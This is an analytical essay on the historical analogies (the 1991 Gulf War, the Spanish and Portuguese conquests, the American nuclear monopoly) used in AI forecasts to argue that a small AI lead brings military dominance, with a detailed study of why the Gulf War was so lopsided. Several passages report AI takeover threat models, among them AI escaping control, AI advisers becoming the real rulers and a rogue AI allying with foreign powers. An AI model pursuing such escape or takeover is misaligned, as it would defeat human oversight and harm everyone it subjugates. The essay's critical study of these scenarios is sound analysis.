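# Historical analogies used to argue that a small AI lead would bring rapid military dominance

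## The argument and the texts that make it

Several influential essays and scenarios about advanced AI argue that a country with a small technological lead could quickly become militarily dominant. The lead, measured by how long the other side would need to catch up, is usually one to three years and sometimes only a few months. AI itself offers no precedent, so the writers turn to history, mainly to three episodes. In the Gulf War of 1991, an American-led coalition defeated the Iraqi army in a ground campaign of about 100 hours. In the early 1500s, small Spanish expeditions brought down the Aztec and Inca empires, while Portuguese fleets took key ports around the Indian Ocean. From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons.

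*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps and calls this one the dominance doctrine. Its adherents expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over all others, because AI systems would take over AI research, so that the gap between first and second place keeps growing, and would also develop and operate new weapons. The doctrine assumes that the leader stays in control of its AI. A second camp largely agrees about the pace of progress but expects the AI to escape everyone's control.

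### A short lead as a large gap

The fullest version of the argument is *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024. OpenAI had fired him in April of that year, and he launched the series alongside an investment fund for artificial general intelligence, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He writes about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. He expects it to amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, who would advance military technology by decades in a few years. According to this compression argument, if a century of progress in weapons fits into less than ten years, a lead of two or three years is worth what a lead of 20 or 30 used to be.

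Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to show how decisive a technological lead of 20 or 30 years can be. He notes that Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and roughly matched or outnumbered the coalition in troops, tanks and artillery. Iraq also had plenty of time to dig in, and attacking a dug-in army normally takes a force three to five times as strong. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He credits the victory to guided munitions, early stealth, better sensors and tank sights, better fighter aircraft and better reconnaissance, none of which he considers "godlike or unfathomable". He concludes that "a lead of a year or two or three on superintelligence" could be just as decisive.

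The argument assumes that a gap of two or three decades in military technology decides wars, and forecasts that superintelligence would open such a gap within a few years. Evidence about the 1991 Gulf War bears only on the assumption. A reader could accept everything Aschenbrenner writes about Iraq and still doubt that factories, test ranges and training grounds would keep up with the automated scientists. He concedes in passing that there are "many frictions that could slow things down". In an earlier chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he allows that robotics might cause "a few years of delay", which is about as long as the AI lead.

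He also thinks it plausible that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if AI systems speed up AI research enough, because months could separate roughly human-level AI from AI well beyond that level. The weapons he has in mind need relatively little manufacturing: hacking that shuts down an opponent's forces, limited drone swarms that threaten its leaders, and engineered pathogens. The Gulf War is a weak analogy here because the coalition won with large numbers of aircraft, tanks and trained crews, and a country a few months ahead would not have had time to build an equivalent force.

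*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that follows a fictional American AI company and its Chinese rival month by month, also features leads of months. In the chapter for August 2027, American defence officials ask whether "a six-month AI lead" could leave an opponent blind and defenceless in cyberwarfare. Chinese leaders conclude that small differences in AI capability today mean critical gaps in military capability tomorrow. China is then two months behind, and the gap is more likely to grow than to shrink, because AI speeds up Chinese research tenfold and American research 25-fold. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, also argues outside the story that the leading country will "by default" accumulate a decisive technological and military advantage, and that the race will end in war, a deal or effective surrender.

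Aschenbrenner invokes the nuclear monopoly in a single sentence, writing that superintelligence will create a situation "unseen since the advent of the atomic era", in which those who have it hold complete dominance over those who do not. This implies that the first years of the atomic age were a time of complete dominance, a claim about the 1940s that historians can check. The nuclear comparison is not usually used this way. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They deal mainly with how to govern a dangerous technology: early attempts at international control, deterrence, inspection, and safety regulation.

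### Small forces and large societies

The Iberian conquests came into the debate largely through *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a blog post by Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), later lead author of *AI 2027*. The post answers the claim that an AI, or any other single actor, would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. Its counterexamples are Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo concluded from them that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, even with a tiny fraction of the world's resources and only slightly better technology and diplomatic skill than its opponents.

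In his post, Kokotajlo supposes that Cortés had found 500 local warriors, given them all his equipment, trained them to use it expertly and gone home. He doubts that they would have taken Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. He concludes that something besides equipment mattered, and guesses that it was strategic and diplomatic cunning the Europeans had learned from earlier conquests. By the same reasoning, an AI takeover might need no new physical technology. He imagines a war between two groups of humans, one of them with AI advisers, in which the advisers end up as the real rulers.

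Kokotajlo wrote that he was not a historian and had relied on Wikipedia articles. When readers objected that epidemics explained the conquests in the Americas, he added a caveat restricting his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption. He withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories.

Aschenbrenner links to this post and repeats its three cases, with about 500, 300 and 1,000 men respectively. He uses them in a different chapter from the Gulf War, to support the claim that whoever controls superintelligence might "be able to overthrow the US government" through hacking, persuasion, economic competition and bioweapons. This passage is about a small group seizing a state, whereas he uses the Gulf War to discuss one state defeating another.

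In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues use Cortés more narrowly still, in a footnote explaining why officials in the story worry less about what a rogue AI could do alone than about what it could do with America's adversaries. Cortés fled the Aztec capital of Tenochtitlan, allied with Tlaxcala and other rival city-states, and returned with mostly native armies to destroy the capital.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the comparison between whole countries in the policy paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They write that a nation with sole possession of superintelligence might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors ...". This condition is stricter than Aschenbrenner's, which is a lead of a year or two over a rival building the same thing. They also draw a different policy from the analogy. Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to win the race and then offer China a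 deal, while Hendrycks and colleagues expect that rival great powers would sabotage a country's project before it reached such a position.

These texts use the same conquest in ways that do not fit together well. Kokotajlo's argument depends on the Spaniards' advantage having been modest, but Hendrycks and colleagues call it overwhelming. The two descriptions are compatible if the outcome was overwhelming and the technical edge was not, but then the conquest no longer shows that the edge produced the outcome. The footnote in *AI 2027* further weakens the case for a technical explanation, because if native armies did most of the fighting, the outcome depended largely on alliances, and a country can seek allies whether it is ahead or behind in AI.

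### Three claims of different size

In these texts, "decisive" and "dominance" refer to at least three different achievements: winning one war, dominating a great power, and dominating the world permanently.

The Gulf War is an example of the smallest degree of dominance. The coalition set out to drive Iraq from Kuwait and did so, against a middling power that had no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to fight for it. The coalition did not gain control of Iraq itself, where Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years.

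The main difference between Iraq and a great power today is that the great power has a second-strike capability, meaning it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. An attacker would have to take that ability away to dominate such a country. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would make this possible, with better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, millions of mouse-sized drones to sabotage the weapons on the ground, and robot factories to turn out thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. His only historical example is the Iranian attack on Israel in 2024, when by his account Israel and its allies stopped 99% of some 300 missiles. Had those missiles carried nuclear warheads, the 1% that got through would have caused about three nuclear explosions.

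Hendrycks and colleagues make the same distinction and name both levels of advantage. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could project power widely and subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact. A country with a "strategic monopoly" would have upset the nuclear balance altogether and could do as it liked with its rivals. Their examples of subnuclear dominance include a cyberweapon that destroys a country's critical infrastructure, so even this level would be far more than a victory in one campaign.

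The usual term for the largest claim is decisive strategic advantage, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Amadori and colleagues quote a definition of it as a position of superiority sufficient for complete world domination, which is more than a state needs to win one war. The definition doesn't specify how long the domination lasts. Bostrom's term for lasting domination is singleton, a world order with a single highest decision-making agency that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has expressed a milder hope of the same kind. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues reproduce, he suggests that democracies might turn superiority in AI into a durable advantage and so bring about an "eternal 1991". The phrase refers to the democracies' position at the end of the Cold War, not to the Gulf War, and its emphasis is on making that position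 permanent.

Nobody has ever dominated the whole world, so the largest claim has no historical precedent. The cases can support it only by extrapolation, and a writer who moves from the first sense of "decisive" to the third has gone beyond what they show.

### What a historical analogy can and cannot do

A single case can prove that something is possible. If Cortés really brought down an empire of millions with 500 men, then it is wrong to say that this can never happen. Kokotajlo's post is strongest as a reply to people who thought a takeover by a weaker party was impossible. But a case from a world without nuclear weapons does not show whether the same thing is possible against a country that has them.

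A case can also suggest a mechanism, such as better sensors that let one side shoot before the other can see it, or an outsider who recruits the enemies of the ruling power. The mechanism may carry over to new circumstances even where little else does, but only if it caused the outcome in the original case, so using the analogy requires knowing why that outcome happened. According to Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, the political scientist Robert Jervis complained that people pay more attention to what has happened than to why it happened.

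The most demanding use of these analogies is to estimate how often a side with a lead of a given size comes to dominate. This requires a set of cases chosen without regard to how they ended. Kokotajlo saw this problem and partly addressed it. Before he had heard of Afonso, he predicted from the first two conquests that there would be others like them from around the same time. He then looked for them and the prediction came true, which is some evidence. But he was searching for successes, and such a search misses the expeditions that sank, starved or lost. The nuclear monopoly happened only once, so it can't establish a frequency either. Hatz defends reasoning from nuclear history but lists the single case and the lack of any counterfactual among its standing weaknesses. A comparison can still supply concepts or a warning when the two technologies differ greatly.

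Research on foreign policy gives reason to be cautious about these analogies. In *Analogies at War* (1992), a standard work on the subject, Yuen Foong Khong found that leaders use analogies to define a situation, assess the stakes and choose a response, and also to judge whether an option would succeed, whether it is right and what dangers it carries. That is a lot to rest on one comparison, and the historian Ernest May thought that policymakers tend to seize on the first one that comes to mind without asking how it might mislead them.

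Policymakers draw on historical analogies even when they believe that nothing like their situation has happened before. David Patrick Houghton's *The Role of Analogical Reasoning in Novel Foreign-Policy Situations* (1996) examines the Carter administration during the Iranian hostage crisis. Many of the participants thought the crisis was unique, but they still used a wide range of historical analogies. Superintelligence is an extreme case of a novel situation, so policymakers are likely to rely heavily on analogies there too.

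The Gulf War has been both a subject of historical analogies and a source of them. George H. W. Bush's handling of the crisis in 1990 and 1991 was full of comparisons with Munich and Vietnam, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute (2016). Mumford, drawing on Bob Woodward's account of the George W. Bush administration, describes the younger Bush's frustration on the day after the September 11, 2001 attacks that everyone around him was thinking of the Gulf War. Bush considered it "the wrong analogy" because it led people to expect a quick and spectacular strike.

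Analogies also persuade people, whether or not they fit. *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action*, a 2025 experimental study, found that appeals to history raise the American public's confidence in its leaders' foreign policy decisions. A vivid case such as the 100-hour ground war can therefore make an argument more convincing than the evidence warrants.

May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt did not expect anyone to give up analogies. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recounts their finding that debates too often skipped the background and went straight to what to do, relying on a simple analogy from the proponent's own memory. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis* (2025) draws from their work the practical rule that people who use an analogy are committed to specific claims about which factors caused the outcome and which did not matter.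 They should also be able to name the evidence that would make the comparison implausible. Anyone who cites the Gulf War to argue that an AI lead would bring rapid dominance, for example, is committed to the view that technology caused the result and that Iraq's generalship, training and isolation were secondary.

### Five questions for every case

Five questions bring those commitments into the open. They apply to each of the historical cases in turn.

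1. How large was the lead? The measure is years, and it is easy to get wrong, because a side can be decades ahead in one technology and level in another. The comparison with AI depends on this number, since a case with a lead of 25 years supports a claim about a lead of two only if the compression argument holds.

2. How long did the winner take to build the force? A design or a prototype wins nothing. A fielded force consists of weapons in useful numbers, with trained crews, supplies and a plan for using them, and the time it took to assemble one may exceed the lead that AI writers have in mind.

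3. What else produced the result? Candidates include allies, disease, money, geography, the loser's mistakes and luck. The more of the outcome they explain, the less remains for technology.

4. How did the opponent respond? A countermeasure is anything an opponent does to reduce a weapon's effect, such as hiding, dispersing, jamming, copying, finding allies or attacking first. Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes as superintelligence approaches, so a country that is ahead may have to survive its rival's response before it can use its lead.

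5. How long did the result last? A battlefield victory can be complete and still leave the loser in power, and a monopoly can end before its owner has got much out of it. Only a lasting result bears on the claim that a short lead in AI would settle the balance of power for good.

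## The 1991 Gulf War: why the result was so lopsided

### From invasion to ceasefire

Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990. Within three days President George H. W. Bush had set the American objectives, chiefly to liberate Kuwait and protect Saudi Arabia and the rest of the Persian Gulf. The first American aircraft and paratroops reached Saudi Arabia quickly, but assembling a force large enough to attack took much longer. In his foreword to the US Army's history of the war, *Certain Victory* (Scales, 1993), General Gordon Sullivan recalled "long, worrisome weeks in the autumn of 1990" when victory was far from assured. In November the United States decided to send reinforcements, including VII Corps, a heavy armoured formation based in Germany. The build-up lasted five and a half months, and Iraq made no effective attack on the arriving troops or the ports they used.

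The air campaign began on January 17, 1991, and continued for 38 days before the ground attack. The coalition (the United States and 38 other nations, by Jamieson's count in *The Victor*, 2015) soon crippled Iraq's air defences and much of its command network. Its aircraft then bombed ground targets almost unopposed for more than a month. According to *Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* (1992), the Pentagon's final report to Congress, coalition aircraft flew more than 100,000 sorties during the war, and 38 aeroplanes were lost.

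Iraq had placed 26 divisions of conscript infantry in fortifications near the Saudi border. Nine better mechanised divisions waited behind them, and eight divisions of the Republican Guard, an all-volunteer force with the best equipment and pay, stayed well to the rear. VII Corps' *The 100 Hour Ground War*, an intelligence report from April 1991, reconstructs the plan behind this layout from captured documents and prisoner interrogations. Iraqi planners wrongly assumed that tactics from the 1980–1988 war against Iran, whose army was mostly infantry, would work again, and that the coalition would head straight for Kuwait. Iraq could not fly reconnaissance, so its commanders did not see two American corps move far to the west.

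On February 24, US Marines broke into the fortified line near the coast while the two corps swept around its western end. The conscripts surrendered in large numbers, with VII Corps alone taking about 26,000 prisoners, but the Republican Guard fought. From February 26, VII Corps spent about 41 hours destroying a force of Guard and regular divisions that was trying to keep the Iraqi army's line of retreat open. It destroyed as many as 1,350 tanks and lost no more than 36 armoured vehicles to enemy fire, according to *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996), the most detailed scholarly attempt to explain the result. The ceasefire came on February 28.

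### Checking the figures

Aschenbrenner writes that the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks. These figures are roughly right and, if anything, understate the imbalance. Stephen Biddle, then a defence analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, counts 240 coalition deaths, 148 of them American, while American Heritage gives 147 Americans killed in action. The total of 292 probably includes deaths in accidents. The Pentagon's report lists 15 American tanks lost in combat and roughly 3,800 Iraqi tanks lost. Estimates of the Iraqi dead are much less certain.

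Aschenbrenner's claim that Iraq matched or outnumbered the coalition is less reliable. Biddle puts the coalition at 795,000 troops. The wartime American estimate for the Iraqis in the theatre was 547,000, but later estimates go as low as 183,000, and the most thorough study puts the number at 200,000 to 220,000 on the eve of the ground attack. Iraqi infantry divisions were well below their official strength and lost more men to casualties and desertion during the bombing. If the lower figures are right, the coalition had more than three times as many people in the theatre, although many of them were aircrew, sailors and supply troops. Aschenbrenner's upper figure of 50,000 Iraqi dead would then be about a quarter of the army that faced the ground attack.

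Numerical superiority does not explain the result either, because the coalition often did not outnumber the Iraqis where the fighting was hardest. At Medina Ridge, an American brigade attacked a Republican Guard brigade that was about the same size and in prepared positions, and destroyed it in 40 minutes without suffering a casualty.

The coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000. That was less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967 and less than a twentieth of Germany's against Poland in 1939 or France in 1940. By Biddle's account, even the best published forecast of casualties was three times too high, most were more than ten times too high, and some official projections were reportedly more than 200 times too high.

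### How much the bombing achieved

One popular explanation is that the air campaign had effectively won the war before the ground attack began. Lewis writes in *The Persian Gulf War* that "air power won the Gulf War." The Air & Space Forces Association's *The Measure of Airpower* (1998) adds that Iraqi tanks left their entrenched positions only twice, to attack the Saudi town of Khafji and to retreat from Kuwait, and that aircraft devastated them both times.

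The most thorough study of the bombing is the Gulf War Air Power Survey, which the US Air Force commissioned in August 1991 and the political scientist Eliot Cohen directed. Biddle uses its data to test the claim. On average, Iraqi units lost about 48% of their tanks to the bombing, 30% of their armoured troop carriers and just under 60% of their artillery. The Republican Guard, which mattered most, lost less than 24% of its tanks. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived, and Biddle estimates that at least 600 of them fought back. By comparison, the whole German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks in July 1944. The survey concluded that Iraq's equipment losses were "not decisive in any direct way".

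The survivors could also move. In the last days before its destruction, the blocking force of some 600 tanks and 600 other armoured vehicles drove into new positions across VII Corps' path. Another Iraqi force of several brigades reached the Marines at the Burqan oil field without significant losses to air attack. Biddle made these points in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), a reply to Thomas Keaney, Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts. They had argued that air power blinded the Iraqi army, pinned it down and even caused its poor coordination. Iraqi troops had shown much the same faults in the war with Iran, which posed no serious threat from the air.

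The political scientist Daryl Press took the argument further in *The myth of air power in the Persian Gulf war* (2001), maintaining that bombing had not seriously weakened Iraq's ability to fight. *Airpower in the Gulf War* (2007), a post on a defence blog, summarises his argument that the air campaign could not have decided the ground war because it did not critically damage Iraqi movement, command and communications, supply lines, morale or numbers. The blogger found the evidence inconclusive.

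Press's account fits the Republican Guard much better than the rest of the army. VII Corps found that the Guard's food stores were generally full while soldiers in other units often went hungry, and the conscripts at the border barely fought. According to War on the Rocks, air power had its greatest effect through the sustained attack on the Iraqi army rather than the better-known strikes on strategic targets.

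The bombing also drove Iraqi crews out of their tanks, an indirect effect that a count of destroyed tanks leaves out. The crews learned that aircraft were targeting vehicles, so they sheltered in bunkers. After weeks of this, many assumed that any explosion meant an air raid, and they were often still in their shelters when American tanks opened fire. The Marine Corps estimated that most of the Iraqi armoured vehicles it destroyed were empty at the time. Air power therefore helped the ground forces even against units it had hardly damaged, which makes it hard to accept that bombing contributed little.

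### What the precision weapons did

Most of the bombs dropped in the war were unguided, although precision-guided munitions are central to the popular memory of it. In a 1997 review of the air campaign, the US General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, found that guided weapons made up about 8% of the munitions used and 84% of their cost. The guided weapons' share of the damage is harder to establish, because aircraft often attacked the same target with both guided and unguided bombs. *Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* acknowledges that American forces also had trouble assessing bomb damage.

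The auditors compared the claims made for these weapons with the strike records. The Pentagon, the Air Force and the main contractor had reported that the F-117 stealth aircraft hit its targets with 80% of its bombs, but the records supported a figure between 41% and 60%. A manufacturer had advertised its laser-guided bombs with the phrase "one target, one bomb", but the auditors found an average of four bombs per target in a sample. Even by the lower figures, the weapons were very accurate. But claims made just after a victory can be much higher than the records support, and the first accounts of the war relied heavily on such claims.

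The Air Power Survey also corrected the record, concluding that the wartime command had overstated Iraqi armour losses by about 300 vehicles. Bloomgarden and Conetta report that Cohen ended the survey by remarking that "if a revolution is to occur, someone must make it." He thought the war pointed towards a fundamental change in warfare, provided that investment continued and armed forces changed their organisation and methods.

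### Better tanks or a worse enemy

Bombing left much of the Guard intact, and Biddle's evidence suggests that the coalition's better tanks don't fully explain the result either. The American M1A1 had a powerful gun, advanced armour and a thermal sight, which detects heat and so works in darkness and through dust. But the Marines fought mainly in 1960s-era M60A1 tanks, mostly without thermal sights, and lost fewer tanks than the Army, even though some of the Iraqi heavy divisions they met fought back. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, American units with M1A1s regularly lost mock battles to a highly skilled practice enemy with simulated Soviet-made T-72s, the Guard's main tank.

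Other writers put the result down to Iraqi weakness. Mueller notes in *The Perfect Enemy* that the coalition's commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, credited the victory to weapons, training, troop quality and Saudi support but did not mention the enemy. Mueller's summary was that "the Americans gave a war and no one showed up." This describes the conscripts well but not the Republican Guard. Iraqi weakness also doesn't explain why the coalition's loss rate was so low by historical standards. The British fought poor opponents in the Italians in North Africa in 1941 and the Argentine conscripts in the Falklands in 1982, and both times lost soldiers at a rate at least ten times as high as the coalition's.

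Biddle argues that the result was so lopsided because technology and Iraqi mistakes multiplied each other's effects. A badly hidden tank is in much greater danger from an enemy who can see and destroy it from 3,000 metres at night than from one who must come within a few hundred metres to hit it. Advanced weapons therefore make each mistake more dangerous, but they are much less effective against a defender who makes none. The attacker also needs skill to find and use the openings that mistakes create.

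### The battle of 73 Easting

Biddle's main evidence comes from the Battle of 73 Easting, fought on the afternoon of February 26. During a sandstorm, three troops of the 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment, each with 20 to 30 armoured vehicles, ran into a brigade of the Republican Guard's Tawakalna Division. Scales describes the first seconds as seen from the tank of Captain H. R. McMaster, who led one of the troops. Visibility was about 900 metres, but McMaster's gunner saw eight hot spots through the thermal sight, and the rangefinder measured the target's distance as 1,420 metres.

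That tank destroyed three Iraqi vehicles with three shots in less than ten seconds. In about 40 minutes, McMaster's nine tanks and 12 lighter Bradley fighting vehicles hit 37 T-72s and 32 other armoured vehicles. By the end of the battle the Iraqis had lost 113 armoured vehicles. They had destroyed one Bradley and killed one American, and the Americans lost a second vehicle to friendly fire.

The Iraqi brigade had made elementary mistakes. Its crews had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles were the only features on a flat plain, so the Americans could see where to aim, and tank rounds passed through the sand. The brigade had laid no systematic minefields. Its forward observation posts gave no warning, and a captured lieutenant said he first knew of the attack when the turret of the next tank blew off. In one sector, 18 minutes passed before the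 Americans saw any return fire. The Americans hit with 85% of their shots.

After the war, researchers surveyed the ground, interviewed participants and built a minute-by-minute record of the battle. Biddle used simulations based on that record to refight the battle under different conditions. The simulations varied two American technologies (thermal sights and control of the air), two Iraqi mistakes (poor positions and lack of warning) and, in one case, the skill of the American advance. The American force had 68 armoured vehicles.

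| What the simulation changed | American technology | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Thermal sights and control of the air | Poor positions, no warning | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly | Thermal sights and control of the air | No warning | 5 |
| Iraqis receive warning | Thermal sights and control of the air | Poor positions | About 2 |
| Iraqis dig in and receive warning | Thermal sights and control of the air | Neither | Almost 50 |
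| No thermal sights | Control of the air | Poor positions, no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights, and Iraqis receive warning | Control of the air | Poor positions | 39 |
| No thermal sights or control of the air | Neither | Poor positions, no warning | 40 |
| Americans arrive strung out | Thermal sights and control of the air | Poor positions, no warning | More than 25 |

In the simulation, when the Iraqis corrected both mistakes, the Americans lost more than 70% of their vehicles despite having all their technology, and Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30. A properly dug position hides the whole tank until its commander sees a target, so thermal sights can't detect it at long range and the fight starts at close quarters. With warning, the crews are already in their tanks. Correcting only one mistake helped the Iraqis very little, because exploiting the other was enough for the Americans.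 Without thermal sights and control of the air, however, the Americans lost about 40 vehicles even when the Iraqis made both mistakes.

These results depend on generous assumptions about the Iraqis. By default, the simulation gives both sides crews of American quality, so correcting the two mistakes produces an almost faultless army with Iraqi equipment. Biddle says in a note that the real Guard would have needed sweeping reforms to fight that well. The US Army also ran its own simulations with shallower positions that left the turrets exposed, and its results were much closer to those for a partly corrected defence, in which American losses stayed low. The simulations support the idea that technology and mistakes multiply each other's effects, but the figure of almost 50 is not a forecast of what a somewhat better Iraqi army would have done.

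Keaney also objected that 73 Easting was unrepresentative because the Iraqis rarely massed in such strength. The battle was a small part of the fighting, involving about 100 of the blocking force's 1,200 or more vehicles and 15 kilometres of a front more than 80 kilometres long. But VII Corps' other battles against that force were similarly one-sided.

### Whether the coalition would have won anyway

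Press wrote a reply to Biddle in 1997, before his article on air power. According to Biddle, Press argued that either the coalition's technology or its skill would have been enough on its own to produce the outcome. At Burqan, for example, Marines with older equipment repelled an Iraqi counterattack without loss. At Wadi al Batin, American tanks won at close range, where Press thought their armour made them nearly invulnerable.

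Biddle answers that Burqan shows only that skilled troops can defend themselves with few losses, while most of the war's hard fighting consisted of attacks on prepared positions, in which the attacker normally loses far more. At Wadi al Batin the Iraqis were poor shots. At least 76 T-72s, firing at very short range, hit American tanks only four to 11 times, but still destroyed four. More accurate gunners who waited for shots at the thinner side armour would have done much more damage.

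Press and Biddle were partly answering different questions. Press wanted to explain why the coalition won a one-sided victory, and he counted Israel's 1967 victory as another, while Biddle wanted to explain why the coalition lost so few people. Biddle agreed that the victory itself had surprised nobody. Keaney argued that even if the Iraqi brigade at 73 Easting had beaten the first wave of American troops, later waves would have overrun it. Biddle doubted that this would have been easy, but replied that his subject was casualties.

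The war is weak evidence that the coalition needed a large technological lead to win. It is better evidence that advanced technology can keep the winner's casualties extraordinarily low, provided that the attacker is skilled and the defender is not. Aschenbrenner's argument about AI depends on low casualties, since he expects superintelligence to let a country destroy a rival's military power without significant casualties of its own.

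Biddle suspects that the result would have been quite similar if the Iraqis had owned American equipment and used it as badly as they used their own. On this view, the outcome depended more on how lethal weapons had become and how differently the two armies used them than on how many years separated their equipment. He still thinks an army with the weapons of 1991 would be in serious trouble against one with another century of development behind it. But the Gulf War does not show how much a technological lead would help against an equally skilled army.

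### Conditions that favoured the coalition

The Pentagon's own report to Congress warned against treating the war as typical. *Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* lists advantages that the United States could not count on again:

- **Time.** The coalition had months to deploy and train, and nobody attacked its forces on the way.
- **Bases.** Saudi Arabia and its neighbours offered ports, airfields and supplies. Much of the airlift also passed through large American-used bases in Germany and Spain that dated from the Cold War.
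- **An isolated enemy.** Iraq had almost no international support, and coalition navies enforced the sanctions that cut off its supplies and revenue. The Soviet threat in Europe had shrunk so much that the United States could move VII Corps out of Germany.
- **Terrain.** Most of the fighting took place in open desert with few civilians, which suited tanks and aircraft.
- **A passive opponent.** Iraq never used its chemical or biological weapons, had no submarines to threaten shipping and did not interfere with American satellites.

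Biddle doubts that the desert was essential. He thinks the United States could win with losses as low on other ground if the enemy made equally serious mistakes. Iraq's passivity is harder to discount, since it gave the coalition the time it needed. Captured Iraqi officers told interrogators that they had expected Saddam Hussein to bluff his way out of a war, and that they assumed Baghdad would negotiate even after the bombing began. The Pentagon's report raises the possibility that a future enemy would strike Saudi Arabia sooner or acquire nuclear weapons first.

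The coalition's limited aims also helped. Its army could achieve them in four days, without having to take Baghdad, fight through Iraqi cities or govern the country afterwards. In its report, the Pentagon judged that the objectives had been achieved, but acknowledged that Saddam Hussein's brutal treatment of his own people continued. Bombing had damaged his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, but dismantling them was left to United Nations inspectors after the war.

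## How the 1991 force was built over two decades

The coalition defeated the Iraqi army in six weeks, using weapons, crews and methods that the United States had been developing since the 1960s, mainly for a war against the Soviet Union in Germany. Iraq bought most of its major weapons abroad and was not trying to match American development, so the United States could spend 20 years on its force without Iraq narrowing the gap. A country whose rival in AI was one to three years behind would not have that much time.

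### The offset strategy

In the late 1970s, the Soviet Union and its allies had about three times as many tanks, artillery pieces and armoured personnel carriers as the forces facing them. William Perry, who ran weapons development at the Pentagon from 1977 to 1981, described this imbalance in a speech reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Perry on Precision Strike* (1997) and said he saw "no conceivable way" of enlarging the American or NATO armies to match. The Soviet Union had also roughly matched the United States in nuclear weapons, so NATO's threat to answer a tank attack with nuclear weapons had become less believable. Perry and Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, therefore tried to offset Soviet numbers with better technology.

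The Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 showed American planners how deadly guided weapons could be. Egyptian infantry destroyed Israeli tanks with portable missiles, and Soviet-made air defences shot down Israeli aircraft. The two sides lost more armour and artillery than the US Army had stationed in Europe, according to War on the Rocks' *The Cold War Offset Strategy*. Tank guns had also improved. Scales writes that a Second World War tank needed an average of 17 rounds to destroy another tank at about 700 metres, while a tank of 1973 needed two at 1,800 metres. The United States had invested in precision bombing and electronic warfare during the Vietnam War. Hasik writes in Joint Force Quarterly that Pentagon leaders had reasonable faith that their advantage in these fields would last.

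Soviet doctrine called for attacks in successive waves, or echelons. Three echelons in column would stretch back about 150 kilometres and take some three days to reach the front. NATO might stop the first and then be overrun by the second or third, so the Americans wanted to hit the later waves before they arrived. According to Small Wars Journal, the plan was for a network of sensors to detect Soviet units while they were forming and track them as they approached. Command posts would quickly identify targets from the sensor data and send their locations straight to missile units and aircraft with guided weapons.

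Each part of this system depended on the others. A guided weapon is little use against a tank column that nobody has located, and the location of a moving column soon goes out of date. Perry called the combination a "reconnaissance strike force" and gave it three components: precision weapons, stealth aircraft to deliver them, and an intelligence system to find the targets. Critics at the time objected that the complicated equipment would fail in the confusion of combat and that soldiers would not be able to operate or maintain it.

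Brown and Perry mostly gave money and priority to work that had already begun. When they took office in 1977, American aircraft had been dropping laser-guided bombs for nine years. Satellite navigation, the Tomahawk cruise missile, the M1 tank and the first stealth aircraft were all in development. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Second Offset* describes an effort that ran through four presidencies and took "the better part of 20 years" to produce results. War on the Rocks quotes Admiral Bill Owens, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that the systems acquired in those years made victory in 1991 "inevitable". Biddle's simulations are evidence against that claim, because the same equipment lost most of its advantage when the simulated defender was well prepared.

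### From first funding to useful numbers

The laser-guided bomb was the quickest of the main weapons to develop. It is an ordinary bomb fitted with a guidance kit. An aircraft or a soldier points a laser at the target, and a sensor on the bomb steers it towards the reflected light. The US Air Force began funding the work in 1965 and tried the bombs in combat in 1968. Their best-known success was bringing down the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam in 1972. According to the Air Force's research laboratory, AFRL, the bridge had survived 800 sorties, in which ten aircraft were lost, before four sorties with laser-guided bombs destroyed it. The laboratory is praising its own field, but even a much less favourable count would leave a large difference. Useful numbers arrived within seven years largely because the kits fitted existing bombs and aircraft. The improved kits that American aircraft used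 against hardened targets in 1991 came in the 1980s.

In 1974 a Pentagon official suggested developing stealth aircraft, which are shaped and coated to return very little radar energy. The Air Force saw limited value in a slow aircraft that could fly only at night. According to *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Cook and colleagues, 2003), an Institute for Defense Analyses study of military research, the Air Force agreed to share the cost once the Pentagon promised not to take the money from programmes the Air Force valued more. Lockheed flew a small test aircraft, Have Blue, in 1977. Perry then ordered a working bomber, the F-117, and chaired its review panel himself. To save time, the programme skipped the usual prototype stage. The first F-117 flew in 1981, the first unit was ready in 1983, and the Air Force received the last of 59 aircraft in 1990.

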